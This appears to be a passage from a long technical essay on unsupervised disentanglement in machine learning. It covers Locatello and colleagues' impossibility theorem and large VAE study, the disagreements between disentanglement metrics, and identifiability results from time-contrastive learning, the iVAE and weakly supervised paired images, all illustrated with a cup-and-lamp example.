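A learner needs both a rule for choosing between codes and data that suit the rule. Suppose a learner has a firm rule for choosing between (p, b) and its rivals. The photographs are the same under both accounts, so the rule makes the same choice under both, which is right under one and wrong under the other. Whether the learner succeeds therefore depends on which kind of room the photographs came from. Conversely, suppose every room has a simple, regular decoder. A learner can't benefit from that regularity if its training objective gives the two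 codes the same score, because nothing in training then uses it.

For this reason, Locatello and colleagues asked future papers to state which biases and hidden supervision they relied on. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius observed in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) that papers on most existing approaches had not done so.

### How new the result was

Locatello and colleagues call the impossibility "perhaps unsurprising" and say that readers who know the literature on causality or ICA may have expected it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result was already twenty years old. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) goes through the same percentile, Gaussian and rotation steps in an appendix and calls the proof well known. Gresele and colleagues later named the map the "rotated-Gaussian" measure-preserving automorphism (an automorphism is a bijection from a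 set to itself).

Locatello's thesis lists several technical differences from the older result. Theorem 1 allows a noisy camera, lets the images have a different number of dimensions from the factors, and covers every factorised prior that has a density. The main conceptual difference is the third property of f, which guarantees that the alternative components are entangled with the originals in every coordinate. The older construction guarantees only that the alternatives are independent of each other. I think the mathematical advance was small, but the form of the theorem mattered. The theorem applies to the informal definition of disentanglement that VAE researchers were already using, and it shows that no method could satisfy that definition from images alone.

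### Dependent and discrete factors

The theorem covers only independent factors, although a footnote predicts that a similar result holds for dependent ones, and Locatello and colleagues kept this footnote in the longer version of 2020. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* contains an argument of the required kind. By a percentile construction like that of Darmois, some reversible map T turns any factors, dependent or not, into independent standard normal variables. We can then rotate these by an orthogonal matrix M and undo T:

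z′ = T⁻¹(M T(z)).

The new factors z′ have the same distribution as z, including the same dependence. If the photographer tends to turn up the lamp when the cup is near the far edge, the new factors show an equally strong tendency, so even knowing the dependence exactly would not distinguish them from the originals. The appendix concludes that the original factors are not identifiable. This is slightly weaker than complete entanglement, since the appendix does not check that every derivative is non-zero. The argument applies to unconditional priors, meaning those that do not vary with anything else the learner observes, such as when each photograph was taken.

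The requirement of a density also excludes discrete factors, such as an object's shape or whether a lamp is on. This gap is odd because all the data sets in Locatello's experiments have only discrete factors, as he notes in his thesis. The same problem arises with discrete factors in simple cases. Let the lamp's state b be "on" in half the photographs, independently of the cup's position p. Define b′ as the lamp's state when the cup is on the left half of the table, and the opposite state when the cup is on the right half. Then b′ is also "on" half the time, wherever the cup is, so (p, b′) has the same distribution as (p, b). But sliding the cup past the middle of the table changes both p and b′.

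### What f does to information

Because f is a bijection, the entangled code contains all the information in the disentangled one. In the example, f is its own inverse, since reflecting twice in the same mirror restores the original. Applying f to (0.779, 0.153) returns (0.9, 0.5), up to rounding. Anyone who knows f can therefore recover the cup's exact position from the entangled code, and a flexible enough classifier could learn to do so from labelled examples.

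The theorem concerns how a code arranges information and does not imply that an encoder must discard any. An encoder could keep every factor in full and still be entangled, so the theorem does not by itself show that every encoder treats something as a nuisance. Locatello makes a related point in his thesis, writing that disentanglement is "mostly about how the information is stored" and that tasks which rely on that structure are most likely to benefit from it.

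The arrangement matters when someone drops a coordinate. Keeping only the first coordinate of (p, b) gives a code for the cup that is invariant to the lamp, but the first coordinate of f(p, b) mixes the cup's position with the lamp's brightness. On the Gaussian scale of step 3, that coordinate is 0.6 times the position minus 0.8 times the brightness, so 36 per cent of its variance comes from the cup and 64 per cent from the lamp. An engineer who meant to remove a nuisance would lose part of the signal and keep most of the nuisance. The map also changes the distances between codes, which matters when an agent uses those distances to pursue a goal.

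### Would a preference for simple decoders settle it?

The rival factors may look contrived because their decoder is more complicated. The decoder for (p, b) models the physics of the room and the camera, while the rival's decoder must undo f, including its percentiles and matrix, before applying the same physics. If learning favors simple decoders, as scientists favor simple theories, it should arrive at (p, b).

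*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) compares modelling the same data with a plain Gaussian prior and with a mixture of Gaussians. The plain prior can work in principle, but the decoder it needs is "likely to be extremely complex", so the paper prefers the mixture, which should be easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues accept that real images may have structure that a learner can exploit, and that training may naturally favour the true factors over f(z). The theorem covers arbitrary data sets and does not account for such structure.

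But a preference for simple decoders is itself an inductive bias, so someone who relies on it has accepted the theorem and supplied the missing assumption. There are two reasons to doubt that this assumption always selects the true factors.

One is that the rival's decoder may be no more complicated. A standard VAE has a Gaussian prior, so its codes are already on the scale of step 3. If the true factors are uniform, the decoder for the disentangled code maps its input t to g(Φ(t)), and the decoder for the entangled code maps its input t to g(Φ(Aᵀt)). A neural decoder usually begins by multiplying the code by a matrix of weights W. To handle the entangled code, it can use WAᵀ instead, as *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* points out for Gaussian factors. This changes neither the size of the network nor the sum of its squared weights, a common measure of complexity in training.

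Measuring simplicity by the length of a complete description does not change this much. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021) proposes choosing the code that gives the shortest combined description of the data and the model. In its example, one eighth of the items need eight numbers each and the rest need one. At 32 bits per number, storing eight numbers for every item takes 256 bits per item, while a code that adapts to the type of item takes an average of 61 because it stores fewer numbers. The map f, by contrast, turns two numbers into two numbers, so both codes describe the photographs at the same length, and only the length of the decoder could differ.

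The simplest account can also be false, which is the other reason for doubt. For example, two light sensors could replace the camera, with readings x₁ = p + b and x₂ = p − b, where p and b are independent standard Gaussian factors. The true decoder has four non-zero weights. The mixed factors u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (p − b)/√2 fit the readings equally well, and their decoder, x₁ = √2 u and x₂ = √2 v, has only two. A learner that prefers the fewest non-zero weights will therefore choose u and v, and more data will not correct this error.

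### The preference that VAEs have

In practice, VAEs can favor some rotated codes over others, though this has little to do with simplicity. Their encoders usually add noise to each coordinate separately, and *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) shows when this breaks the tie between rotations. In the linear Gaussian case, separate noise exactly matches the uncertainty about the factors when they change the measurements in directions at right angles to each other. If their effects are also equal in size, every rotation meets this condition and the tie remains, as with the sensors p + b and p − b. If the sizes differ, only one set of axes meets it.

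Those axes need not be the true ones. In the earlier example, the sensors read 2p + b and p + 2b. Moving the cup changes the readings in the direction (2, 1), and brightening the lamp changes them in the direction (1, 2). These two directions are far from perpendicular. The mixed factors u and v act in the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and u has three times the effect of v. A linear VAE would therefore learn the entangled pair. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) explicitly assumes that the decoder satisfies the right-angle condition and derives identifiability from this assumption, which is false for these sensors.

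Zietlow and colleagues tested whether the success of VAEs on standard images depends on a match of this kind. They slightly altered each image in two widely used data sets, dSprites and Shapes3D, to change the local pattern of variance but not the factors. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that used time order did as well as before. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) reports a similar failure on XYSquares, an artificial data set built so that different positions of a square are all equally far apart when compared pixel by pixel. When the researchers reduced the spacing so that neighbouring positions overlapped, disentanglement improved. In both studies the images still came from a few independent factors, but the fit between the pixels and the method's bias changed.

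## The experiment with 12,000 models, and why some succeeded

The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a VAE can still find the true factors if its bias suits the images. Locatello and colleagues published an experiment alongside the theorem to test how often this happens and whether anyone could recognise it without labels. They trained more than 12,000 models. Repeating the experiment would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

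### The design

The study covered β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. DIP-VAE-I decorrelates the encoder's mean codes, and DIP-VAE-II decorrelates codes sampled from the encoder. The researchers chose six penalty strengths in advance for each of the six methods (for β-VAE, values of β from 1 to 16). They trained every combination on seven data sets with 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. This produced 12,600 models.

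Every model had the same network architecture, optimiser and code length (ten coordinates). Most of the images were synthetic. dSprites shows a simple white shape on a black background, and three harder versions add random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. The other data sets were Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. The researchers trained the models on images alone and used the factor labels afterwards to score the codes.

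### Two ways to score a code

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score measures whether some coordinate of the code settles down when one factor stops varying:

1. Pick a factor at random, hold it at a random value, and draw 64 images in which the other factors vary freely.
2. Compute the variance of each coordinate across these images, divided by its variance across the whole data set.
3. Record which coordinate varied least.
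4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and note for each coordinate which factor was most often the constant one when that coordinate varied least.
5. Use these pairings to guess the constant factor in 5,000 new batches. The score is the share of correct guesses.

The *mutual information gap* (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, measures whether a single coordinate has a monopoly on each factor. For each factor zₖ, let v and v′ be the two coordinates that share the most information with it. Then

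MIG = average over k of [I(v; zₖ) − I(v′; zₖ)] / H(zₖ),

where I is mutual information and H(zₖ) is the factor's entropy, the amount of information needed to specify its value. The study estimated both by sorting values into 20 bins.

The two scores can differ greatly. The table gives both scores for four codes of the cup and the lamp, assuming independent standard Gaussian factors and ignoring sampling error.

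| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| (p, b) | 1 | 1 |
| ((p + b)/√2, (p − b)/√2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.6p − 0.8b, −0.8p − 0.6b) | 1 | about 0.1 |
| (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The code in the third row is the mixture from the theorem's proof. When p is constant, the code's first coordinate keeps 64 per cent of its variance and the second keeps 36 per cent, so the second always varies less. When b is constant, the first varies less. The guesses are therefore always right, even though each factor moves both coordinates. The MIG is low because the coordinates share 0.22 and 0.51 nats of information with p (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the difference is small compared with an entropy of two to three nats.

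The study used four other metrics. One, DCI Disentanglement, trains a predictor for each factor and checks whether each coordinate matters for predicting only one factor.

### How much the method mattered

On average across data sets and metrics, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed, which was the only difference between models with the same method, strength and data. On Cars3D, a model with a lucky seed and a poor strength often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good strength.

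Locatello and colleagues concluded that regularization strength and random seed matter more than the method. The averages support this for the two combined, which account for 63 per cent of the variance in scores, but strength alone added only 22 percentage points to what the method explained.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets, and no method was consistently the best. For one metric, the method explained 1 per cent of the variance on Cars3D and 89 per cent on the *Scream* images. Some of that 89 per cent may be due to AnnealedVAE alone, which did badly on the *Scream* images. On SmallNORB, method and strength together explained between 72 and 89 per cent of the variance, depending on the metric, which left little for the seed to explain. On the noisy version of dSprites, they explained between 20 and 50 per cent.

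These figures apply to one convolutional architecture and to images with a few independent, evenly distributed, discrete factors. The researchers acknowledge these limits and add that some methods might have done better with other regularization strengths.

### Choosing a model without labels

Training 50 models with different seeds helps only if an engineer can recognise the best one, and every disentanglement metric in the study needs either many labels or control over the process that generates the images. Locatello and colleagues looked for a substitute among quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation. None of these consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, because an entangled code can fit the images as well as a disentangled one, but it does not prove it for these data sets.

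They also tried borrowing settings from labeled data. In each trial they picked a seed, a metric and a data set, and found the method and strength with the highest score. They then compared a model with those settings but a randomly drawn seed to a model chosen at random. The table shows how often the selected settings did at least as well as the random model, in the original study and in the longer 2020 version.

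| Where the selected settings were tested | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same metric | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data, different metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data, same metric | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data, different metric | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Settings borrowed from other data sets did only slightly better than settings picked at random, which would succeed about half the time. They transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but those are nearly the same data set. Even with good settings, the engineer has 50 models trained from different seeds and no way to tell which of them worked.

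### Independent samples, dependent means

Most of the methods penalise dependence among the dimensions of codes sampled from the encoder, but people use the encoder's mean as the representation. Locatello and colleagues estimated the total correlation, a measure of this dependence, for both by fitting Gaussian distributions to the codes of 10,000 images. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, they substantially raised the total correlation of the mean codes, and for FactorVAE they raised it less. It stayed low for DIP-VAE-I, as expected of a method that constrains the means directly.

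Sampled coordinates can have a low total correlation even when their means have a high one. Suppose the mean of the first coordinate has variance 0.9 and the encoder adds noise with variance 0.1. The mean of the second coordinate is always one tenth of the first mean, and its noise has variance 0.991. Both sampled coordinates then have variance one, with a correlation of 0.09 and a total correlation of only 0.004 nats. But the two means are perfectly correlated, so their total correlation is infinite. A higher β encourages the encoder to add more noise, which can make the samples nearly independent while the means remain dependent.

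### Did higher scores make the codes more useful?

One of the main hopes for disentangled codes was that later tasks would need fewer labelled examples. The study tested this on the simplest possible task, predicting the factors from the code. For each model, the researchers divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. A model that learns well from few examples should have a high ratio.

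Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio of accuracy with 100 examples to accuracy with 10,000. There were exceptions on Shapes3D and, to some extent, Cars3D, where models with a high MIG or DCI score made better use of 100 examples when the predictor was an ensemble of decision trees. A high ratio can also result from poor accuracy with both 100 and 10,000 examples, as it did for some AnnealedVAE models on the *Scream* images.

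Few of the models were well disentangled, so the result is little evidence of what a properly disentangled code could do. Also, if the predictor is flexible, how well it predicts every factor hardly depends on how the code arranges its information. In the 2020 version, Locatello and colleagues point to fairness and abstract visual reasoning as areas where later experiments showed a benefit from disentanglement.

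### Why the metrics disagree

The 2020 version also added a seventh metric and an eighth data set, MPI3D, which contains photographs of a robotic arm. This brought the total to more than 14,000 models. The findings about methods and seeds held up, and most of the new analysis concerned the metrics.

Locatello and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between metrics to a distinction that Eastwood and Williams drew in 2018. In their narrower sense, a code is disentangled if each coordinate captures at most one factor. It is *compact*, or complete, if each factor appears in only one coordinate. For factors p and b, the code (p, 2p, b) is disentangled but not compact, because p appears in two coordinates. A single coordinate that stored p in its odd decimal places and b in its even ones would be compact but not disentangled. MIG measures compactness, while the FactorVAE score and DCI Disentanglement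 are closer to measuring disentanglement in the narrow sense.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two models. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally good when the researchers varied one coordinate at a time and inspected the decoded images. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but their DCI scores were 0.77 and 0.94.

Metrics also differ in how they estimate the link between a factor and a coordinate. Some use mutual information, and others use the accuracy of a trained predictor. Changing only this step often changed the models' ranking. The researchers recommend the DCI formula, ideally calculated with both kinds of estimate. The disagreement helps explain why settings selected with one metric did so much worse under another, even on the same data.

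### Why VAEs disentangle toy images at all

Some of the models did score well, and the independence penalties cannot explain why. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) offers an explanation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. According to the paper, VAEs tend to align their coordinates with these directions because their encoders add separate noise to each coordinate. This effect was unintended, since designers chose that kind of noise to make the calculations easy.

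A linear decoder x = Wz, with measurement noise of variance one, shows how this favours some rotations of the code over others. Let wᵢ be the change in x when coordinate i of z rises by one.

1. The encoder adds noise of variance σᵢ² to coordinate i. This makes the reconstruction worse, at an average cost of ½σᵢ²|wᵢ|².
2. The KL term charges ½(σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²) for the same noise, so making the noise very small is also expensive.
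3. The sum of the two is lowest when σᵢ² = 1/(1 + |wᵢ|²). Coordinates with a large effect on the data therefore get little noise.
4. With the noise at this level, the total cost is ½ Σ ln(1 + |wᵢ|²).

Rotating the code, and the decoder to match, changes no other term in the objective. Training therefore favors the rotation with the lowest total penalty, which by Hadamard's inequality is a rotation that makes the directions wᵢ perpendicular. For the sensors that read 2p + b and p + 2b, the penalty is ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, for the true factors and ½ ln 20, or about 1.50 nats, for the mixed factors u and v, so a linear VAE learns the wrong pair.

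A neural decoder is approximately linear near any given code, and Rolínek and colleagues argued that the same pressure operates there. In camera images, this pressure can favour the true factors. If a lamp multiplies every pixel by b, the image is x = b·s(p), where s(p) is the scene at unit brightness with the cup at position p. Turning up the lamp changes the image in the direction s(p), and sliding the cup changes it in the direction s′(p). These directions are perpendicular if the sum of the squared pixel values in s(p) stays the same as the cup slides. On a plain table it does, because sliding the cup only moves the same pixel values to a different place. If one end of the table is darker, the sum changes, so the directions are no longer perpendicular. A plain background, like that of dSprites, therefore suits the bias of a VAE for a reason unrelated to whether the factors are independent.

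The large study partly supports this account. Locatello and colleagues found that their models tended either to give a factor one coordinate or to mix several factors across several coordinates, and less often spread one factor over several coordinates. The better evidence is that the leading VAE methods failed on Zietlow and colleagues' altered images. Alignment helps explain why some data sets are easier than others, but it does not by itself explain why two seeds give such different results on the same images.

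### Correlated factors

The factors in all these data sets are independent, which is the most favourable case for the penalties. If the photographer turns up the lamp whenever the cup is near the far edge, p and b are correlated, and the total correlation of the code (p, b) is above zero. If the factors are also Gaussian with equal variance, p + b and p − b are independent, so their total correlation is zero. A penalty on total correlation then favours the mixture over the true factors.

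For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on images in which they had correlated some of the factors. The models learned these correlations and reproduced them in their codes. If brightness is correlated with position, deleting the brightness coordinate may therefore leave some information about brightness in the code and damage the information about position. Träuble and colleagues could correct a trained model with a few labels, or reduce the problem by using weak supervision during training.

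### Whether the scores can be trusted

Correlated factors also distort the scores. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested common metrics on codes that they calculated directly from known factors, so any error had to come from the metric and not from training. They also reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the most common metric, used in 25 of them, was the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). It pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the average strength of correlation is as high as possible, and reports that average.

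Treated as a code for p and b, the two sensor readings, 2p + b and p + 2b, have an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when the factors have a correlation of 0.9, even though the mixing is the same. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of an entangled code like this one approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. DCI Disentanglement has the opposite fault in their tests, falling almost to zero for entangled codes that have lost no information.

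MCC also gives a perfect score to a code that keeps one factor and discards the others, because it counts only the pairs it can form. The code (p) scores as well as (p, b), so a high MCC is not evidence that an encoder has kept brightness. Even noise can score well when the number of coordinates is large relative to the number of samples. In one test with half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a random code for comparison. A simpler measure, R², measures how much of the variation in the factors a linear predictor can recover. It avoids the problems with correlation and noise, but gives the same score to a disentangled code and a rotated one.

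These results make it harder to accept a single high score as proof that a newer method has recovered the true factors, especially when those factors are correlated. They do not overturn the 2019 study, which scored ten-coordinate codes on thousands of images with independent factors. The new tests also exclude discrete factors, which all the 2019 data sets have.

Another difficulty is that every score needs a list of true factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code for temperature and current contains all the information, but a code for all four is also a reasonable description. They conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and that nobody can determine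 it from the representation alone.

### Known concepts in language models

Researchers now use the same metrics to study what trained language models represent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They passed the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and analysed the activations with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

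The features looked well disentangled on the correlational metrics. Most responded to only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over many features, and classifiers generally needed about ten features to reach their best performance at detecting a concept. Simple classifiers trained with labels identified the concepts much better than the sparse autoencoders did, until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9.

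Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each concept, they took the feature most correlated with it, set that feature to five times its highest normal value, and measured how much each concept's representation changed in the model's last layer. They define *selectivity* as the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others. For a standard type of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M, mean selectivity was 0.29 when the concepts were almost uncorrelated, so the side effects added up to more than three times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine possible side effects, so the average side effect was still smaller than the intended effect. The best mean for any type of autoencoder was 0.84.

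Each feature affected several concepts by itself. Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interaction between features did not cause the side effects. This may be because the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. The experiment used artificial sentences and only four concepts, so it does not show how common such side effects are in ordinary use.

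One type of sparse autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of sentences in which some concepts change. It identified the concepts about equally well at every level of correlation, including perfect correlation, but its mean selectivity was only between 0.29 and 0.50.

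## Time, labels and paired images as side information, 2016 to 2020

The 2019 theorem applies to a collection of photographs with no order and no accompanying information. Real photographs often come with a time stamp, the photographer's name, or a second picture taken a moment later. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that time structure, or similar "auxiliary" information, can make nonlinear ICA identifiable. The first general result of this kind appeared three years before the impossibility theorem.

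### Telling time segments apart

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, trained a neural network to guess which part of a recording a measurement came from. Their method, *time-contrastive learning* (TCL), has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into segments, for example of equal length, and number them.
2. Label each data point with the number of its segment.
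3. Train a network to predict the label. Its last hidden layer computes a list of features h(x), and its output layer scores each segment with a weighted sum of them.
4. Discard the output layer and apply linear ICA to h(x).

The theory assumes that the decoder stays the same throughout, that the factors are independent, and that their distributions differ between segments. In the simplest version, factor i has the following log density in segment τ:

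log p_τ(sᵢ) = λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(τ).

Here q is a fixed function, λᵢ(τ) is a number that can differ between segments, and Zᵢ(τ) makes the probabilities add up to one. For a Gaussian factor with mean zero, q(s) is −s²/2 and λ is one divided by the variance.

With unlimited data, the network's score for a segment equals log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x), apart from a constant. Each of these log densities contains a complicated term for how the decoder stretches space. The decoder is the same in every segment, so this term cancels, leaving

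Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) = w_τ · h(x) + constant,

where w_τ holds the output weights for segment τ. Each segment after the first therefore supplies one linear equation in the quantities q(sᵢ).

Suppose that the cup's position p and the lamp's brightness b are Gaussian with mean zero, and that a film of the table has three segments.

| Segment | Variance of p | Variance of b | λ for p | λ for b |
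|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |

The network must compute p² + 2b² to tell segment 2 from segment 1, and 3p² + b² to tell segment 3 from segment 1. Twice the second expression minus the first is 5p², and three times the first minus the second is 5b². The variances are unknown, so these multiples can't be calculated directly. But the network's features are linear mixtures of p² and b², which are independent and non-Gaussian, so linear ICA can separate them.

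Squaring loses the sign, so a cup to the left of centre looks the same as one equally far to the right. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign can be recovered in principle, because the images with p = 0 split the set of possible images in two, but they warn that this may be very hard in practice. The order of the factors is still undetermined, and each factor may be rescaled by any strictly increasing or decreasing function. The cup's position might come out as p or as p³, so the result does not determine the distances between codes.

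In a simulation, TCL recovered 20 factors reasonably well after a neural network had mixed them nonlinearly, while the three methods compared with it failed. Recovery improved with more segments and got worse with more layers in the mixing network.

The researchers also applied TCL to magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. They then used the features to tell whether the volunteers, in other sessions, were hearing, seeing or feeling something, or resting. TCL features gave higher accuracy than the alternatives. Nobody knows the true sources in a brain, so this test measured whether the features were useful, not whether TCL had recovered the sources. The researchers gave each person and session a separate output layer because a single classifier for all the sessions tended to learn artificial differences between them.

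### What the choice of segments leaves out

Someone also has to decide how to cut a film of the cup and the lamp into segments. Suppose the lamp follows the same routine every day, while the cup moves about more on some days than on others, at no particular hour. The distribution of brightness then differs between hour-long segments but is the same in every day-long segment, even though the lamp changes all day. With day-long segments, λ for b is therefore constant, b disappears from the equation, and the network needs only p² to tell the days apart.

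Hyvärinen and Morioka present this as dimension reduction. If the code has only as many coordinates as there are factors whose distributions change, TCL recovers those factors and leaves out the rest. This code suits the robot that places cups but is useless to the robot that sets the lighting. Whoever chose day-long segments made brightness a nuisance factor, perhaps without meaning to.

Brightness may still be recoverable. Once p is known, we can take all the photographs with the cup in one place and rank them by average pixel value. If that value rises with brightness, the ranking gives the percentile of b. This is Darmois's second step, which works here because the first coordinate is a true factor. With a smooth decoder and only these two factors, any smooth second coordinate that is independent of p and completes the code must be a rescaled b. But if the lamp's colour also has the same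 distribution every day, independence is no longer enough to identify brightness, because another code could mix brightness and colour, even in a different way for each position of the cup.

TCL also fails if the factors' variances change in step. Suppose p and b have the same variance on any given day, and this variance is larger on busy days. The network can then tell the days apart using only p² + b², and rotating the factors leaves that sum unchanged. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the variances to change "sufficiently independently of each other".

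### A prior that depends on u

TCL learns features but does not model the images. The *identifiable VAE*, or iVAE, which *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* introduced, does both. It replaces the VAE's fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u), where u is something else the learner observes, such as a time segment, a class label or the previous frame of a film. For n factors, the prior is

p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

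Each factor has k statistics Tᵢⱼ, and u sets their weights λᵢⱼ(u). The function Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) again makes the probabilities add up to one. If u changes both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian factor, the statistics are z and z², so k = 2. The factors must be independent for each value of u, but they can be correlated across the whole collection. For example, p and b can be correlated overall because evening photographs tend to have a bright lamp and a cup near the far edge, as long as p and b are independent at any given hour.

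The image is x = f(z) plus noise, and the main theorem has four conditions:

- The decoder f is injective, meaning that different factors always give different images before the noise is added.
- The Fourier transform of the noise density is almost never zero, so one can undo the blurring in principle. Gaussian noise qualifies.
- The statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and no statistic of a factor is a linear combination of its others.
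- There are at least nk + 1 values of u for which the differences λ(u) − λ(u₀), measured from one of these values u₀, form an invertible matrix.

For the cup and the lamp, this means at least three values of u if only the variances change and five if the means change too. The proof subtracts log densities as TCL does. It shows that if two models fit the data equally well, with codes z and z′, then

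T(z) = A T′(z′) + c,

where T and T′ list the statistics of the two models, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. This still allows a linear mixture. Two further theorems reduce A to a reordering of the factors, apart from changes within each one, when the functions involved are smooth enough. One requires at least two statistics per factor. The other allows a single statistic if it both rises and falls, as z² does. Each coordinate is then a function of one true factor.

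### Why variation across u breaks the rotation

Plotted with p on one axis and b on the other, the data for each value of u form a separate cloud of dots. Suppose that in the morning p has variance 4 and b has variance 1, so the cloud is an ellipse lying along the p axis. A 45-degree rotation tilts the ellipse and gives the new coordinates a correlation of 0.6. The model requires the coordinates to be independent within the morning, which rules out this rotation.

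One ellipse would not be enough to identify the coordinates, because squashing it into a circle, turning it and stretching it back gives different coordinates with exactly the same distribution. But suppose that in the afternoon both variances are 1. The same map then gives coordinates with a correlation of −0.6 instead of 0. A rival model can't use a different map for the afternoon, because the decoder does not depend on u. The map in the 2019 theorem has the same weakness, since it uses the percentiles of one particular distribution.

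Variation in the averages alone does not help if the factors are Gaussian. Suppose the lamp is brighter in the evening and the cup is further left in the afternoon, but both variances are always 1. The clouds are circles with different centres. Rotating all the clouds together moves the centres but leaves the circles round, and the prior allows any centres. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* proves that the rotation cannot be determined in this case, so adding more hours would not help.

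The researchers tested the iVAE on simulated data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points. Its mean correlation coefficient was above 0.95, while a plain VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover the factors. This score can mislead when factors are correlated, but here the researchers varied each factor's distribution independently. They also built a data set in which one measurement was enough to identify the segment. TCL classified these segments accurately without separating the factors, but the iVAE still recovered the factors because it has to model all the measurements. The researchers originally claimed that the theorem also covers discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments suggest that it may still be true.

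The choice of u matters, much as the choice of segments does in TCL. If u is the name of the employee who took the photograph, and employees differ in where they put cups but not in how they set the lamp, the fourth condition fails. Training an iVAE to reproduce the photographs still favors keeping brightness, but the theorem no longer guarantees that brightness gets its own coordinate. If u is the hour instead, brightness may vary with it while position does not.

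If the lamp never changes, the photographs contain no evidence of what a different brightness would look like. The code for a photograph taken in a dimmer room then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Later work has reduced the number of values of u required. Wu (2026) notes in *Beyond ICA* that TCL and the iVAE need more than 2d values for d Gaussian factors. Wu reports that a result by Yang and colleagues requires only two observed classes if the decoder preserves volume. Wu's own theorem restricts the decoder differently and uses unlabelled mixture components in place of u.

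### Pairs that share unknown factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) used a second photograph as the side information. In its model, the factors for the first photograph are drawn at random. The second photograph shares a randomly chosen set S of those factors, and the other k are redrawn. The learner receives both photographs but not S.

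When only the cup moves between the two images of a pair, the code (p, b) changes in one coordinate, but the rival code from the 2019 theorem changes in both. A learning method that requires one coordinate to stay the same can therefore rule out the rival code.

The paper's theorem assumes a smooth, invertible decoder, independent continuous factors, and a fixed, known k. It also requires, for every factor, a nonzero probability that two independent draws of S have only that factor in common. Any model that matches the distribution of pairs then recovers the factors up to order and rescaling. For the cup and the lamp, some pairs must differ only in position and others only in brightness.

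In practice k is unknown and can vary from pair to pair. The main algorithm, Ada-GVAE, guesses which coordinates to tie together:

1. Encode both photographs. For each coordinate, this gives two Gaussian distributions.
2. Compute the KL divergence δᵢ between the two distributions for each coordinate.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δᵢ.
4. Treat every coordinate below the threshold as shared, and replace its two means with their average and its two variances with theirs.
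5. Decode both photographs from the altered codes, and train the network with the β-VAE objective.

Suppose the cup moves by 0.5, the lamp stays the same, and the encoder's noise has standard deviation 0.1. For two Gaussians with this spread, δ is the squared difference of the means divided by 0.02. With the code (p, b), δ is 12.5 for position and 0 for brightness, so the algorithm ties brightness without losing any information.

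With the entangled code (0.6p − 0.8b, −0.8p − 0.6b), the coordinates change by 0.3 and −0.4, so the values of δ are 4.5 and 8, and the threshold is 6.25. The algorithm ties the first coordinate, which moves it by 0.15 in each photograph. A decoder that correctly inverts the code then misplaces the cup by 0.09 and gets the brightness wrong by 0.12. With paired photographs, entanglement therefore increases the reconstruction error, which it did not do with single photographs.

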